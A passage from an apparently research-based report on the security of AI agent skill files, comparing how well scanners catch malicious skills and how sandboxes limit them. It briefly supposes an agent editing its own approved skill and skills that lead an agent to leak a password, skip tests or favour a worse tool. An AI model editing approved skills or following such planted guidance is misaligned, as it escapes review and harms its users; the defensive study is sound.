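The agent could also change an approved skill, since many agents can edit files. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes that a loaded skill stay fixed for the session. A person would have to approve any edit, and the new version would need another check before the next session.

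### How well scanners work

Scanners can read far more skills than people can. Yang and colleagues tested six of them on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills. Four of the six can use a language model, and the table gives the results with whichever of three models produced the best overall score:

| Scanner | Uses a language model? | Malicious skills missed | Benign skills blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
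| skill-vetter | Yes | 7.0% | 6.3% |
| skill-scanner | Yes | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| skillspector | Yes | 5.8% | 22.2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Yes | 13.9% | 8.5% |
| skillscan-security | No | 14.9% | 50.4% |
| ClawHub's own rules | No | 92.6% | 0% |

None of the marketplaces in the study uses skill-vetter, the best overall scanner. Because malicious skills are rare, even a scanner with low error rates can block far more benign skills than malicious ones. If 300 of a marketplace's 100,000 skills were malicious, skill-vetter, at its error rates, would catch 279 and miss 21, but it would also block about 6,280 benign skills. Only about 4 percent of the skills it blocked would be malicious.

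Scanners may also do worse in real marketplaces than they did in this test. Researchers had created most of the test's malicious skills, and scanners tended to score lower on the ones that came from real marketplaces.

Many false alarms came from ordinary behaviour that looks dangerous out of context. One scanner blocked a phone-calling skill because it sent an access key to the service that had issued the key. In many misses, the scanner found the harmful behaviour but wrongly dismissed it. This happened in 151 of skill-vetter's 177 misses across the three models.

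Even several scanners together can't reliably show whether a skill is safe. Xiong and Zhang found that three scanners that ClawHub uses disagreed on 23,702 of 61,990 skills. In a small sample that people also reviewed, the scanners caught between 22 and 61 percent of the skills that the reviewers thought needed attention. The reviewers would also have flagged about 24 percent of the skills that all three scanners passed, though for any serious concern, not only malice.

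A scanner built to detect malice may also miss honest mistakes. *Scan Before You Install* (2026), which presents a competing scanner, found that two existing scanners had marked more than 97 percent of the problems they missed as safe. Insecure code and faulty dependencies were among the problems they missed most.

Scanner warnings are so common that users may stop reading them, as they do with permission prompts. On ClawHub, skillspector advises against installing 45.8 percent of the skills it has checked. It can also be unclear whether a marketplace scans skills at all. Yang and colleagues list SkillsMP as having no scanner, but Pandey and colleagues cite SkillsMP documentation that describes automatic scans at installation.

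### Limiting access while the skill runs

Schmotz and colleagues recommend treating every skill file as untrusted and giving the agent only the access that the skill needs. Permission rules and sandboxes can limit access this way without anyone having to determine whether the skill's author is malicious or careless. They also apply to files that nobody read and to web pages that changed after the review.

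Many skills need risky access to do their job. Pandey and colleagues found 628 listings, about one in ten, that combined access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. The deploy skill needs the server's password and a network connection. A sandbox that allowed connections only to the company's own server would stop the skill from sending the password elsewhere, but the skill could still upload a broken page.

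Access limits also don't correct bad advice. If a skill tells the agent to skip the tests, every command the agent runs may still be permitted. And access limits don't stop the model from choosing the worse of two permitted tools because its description makes it seem better than it is.
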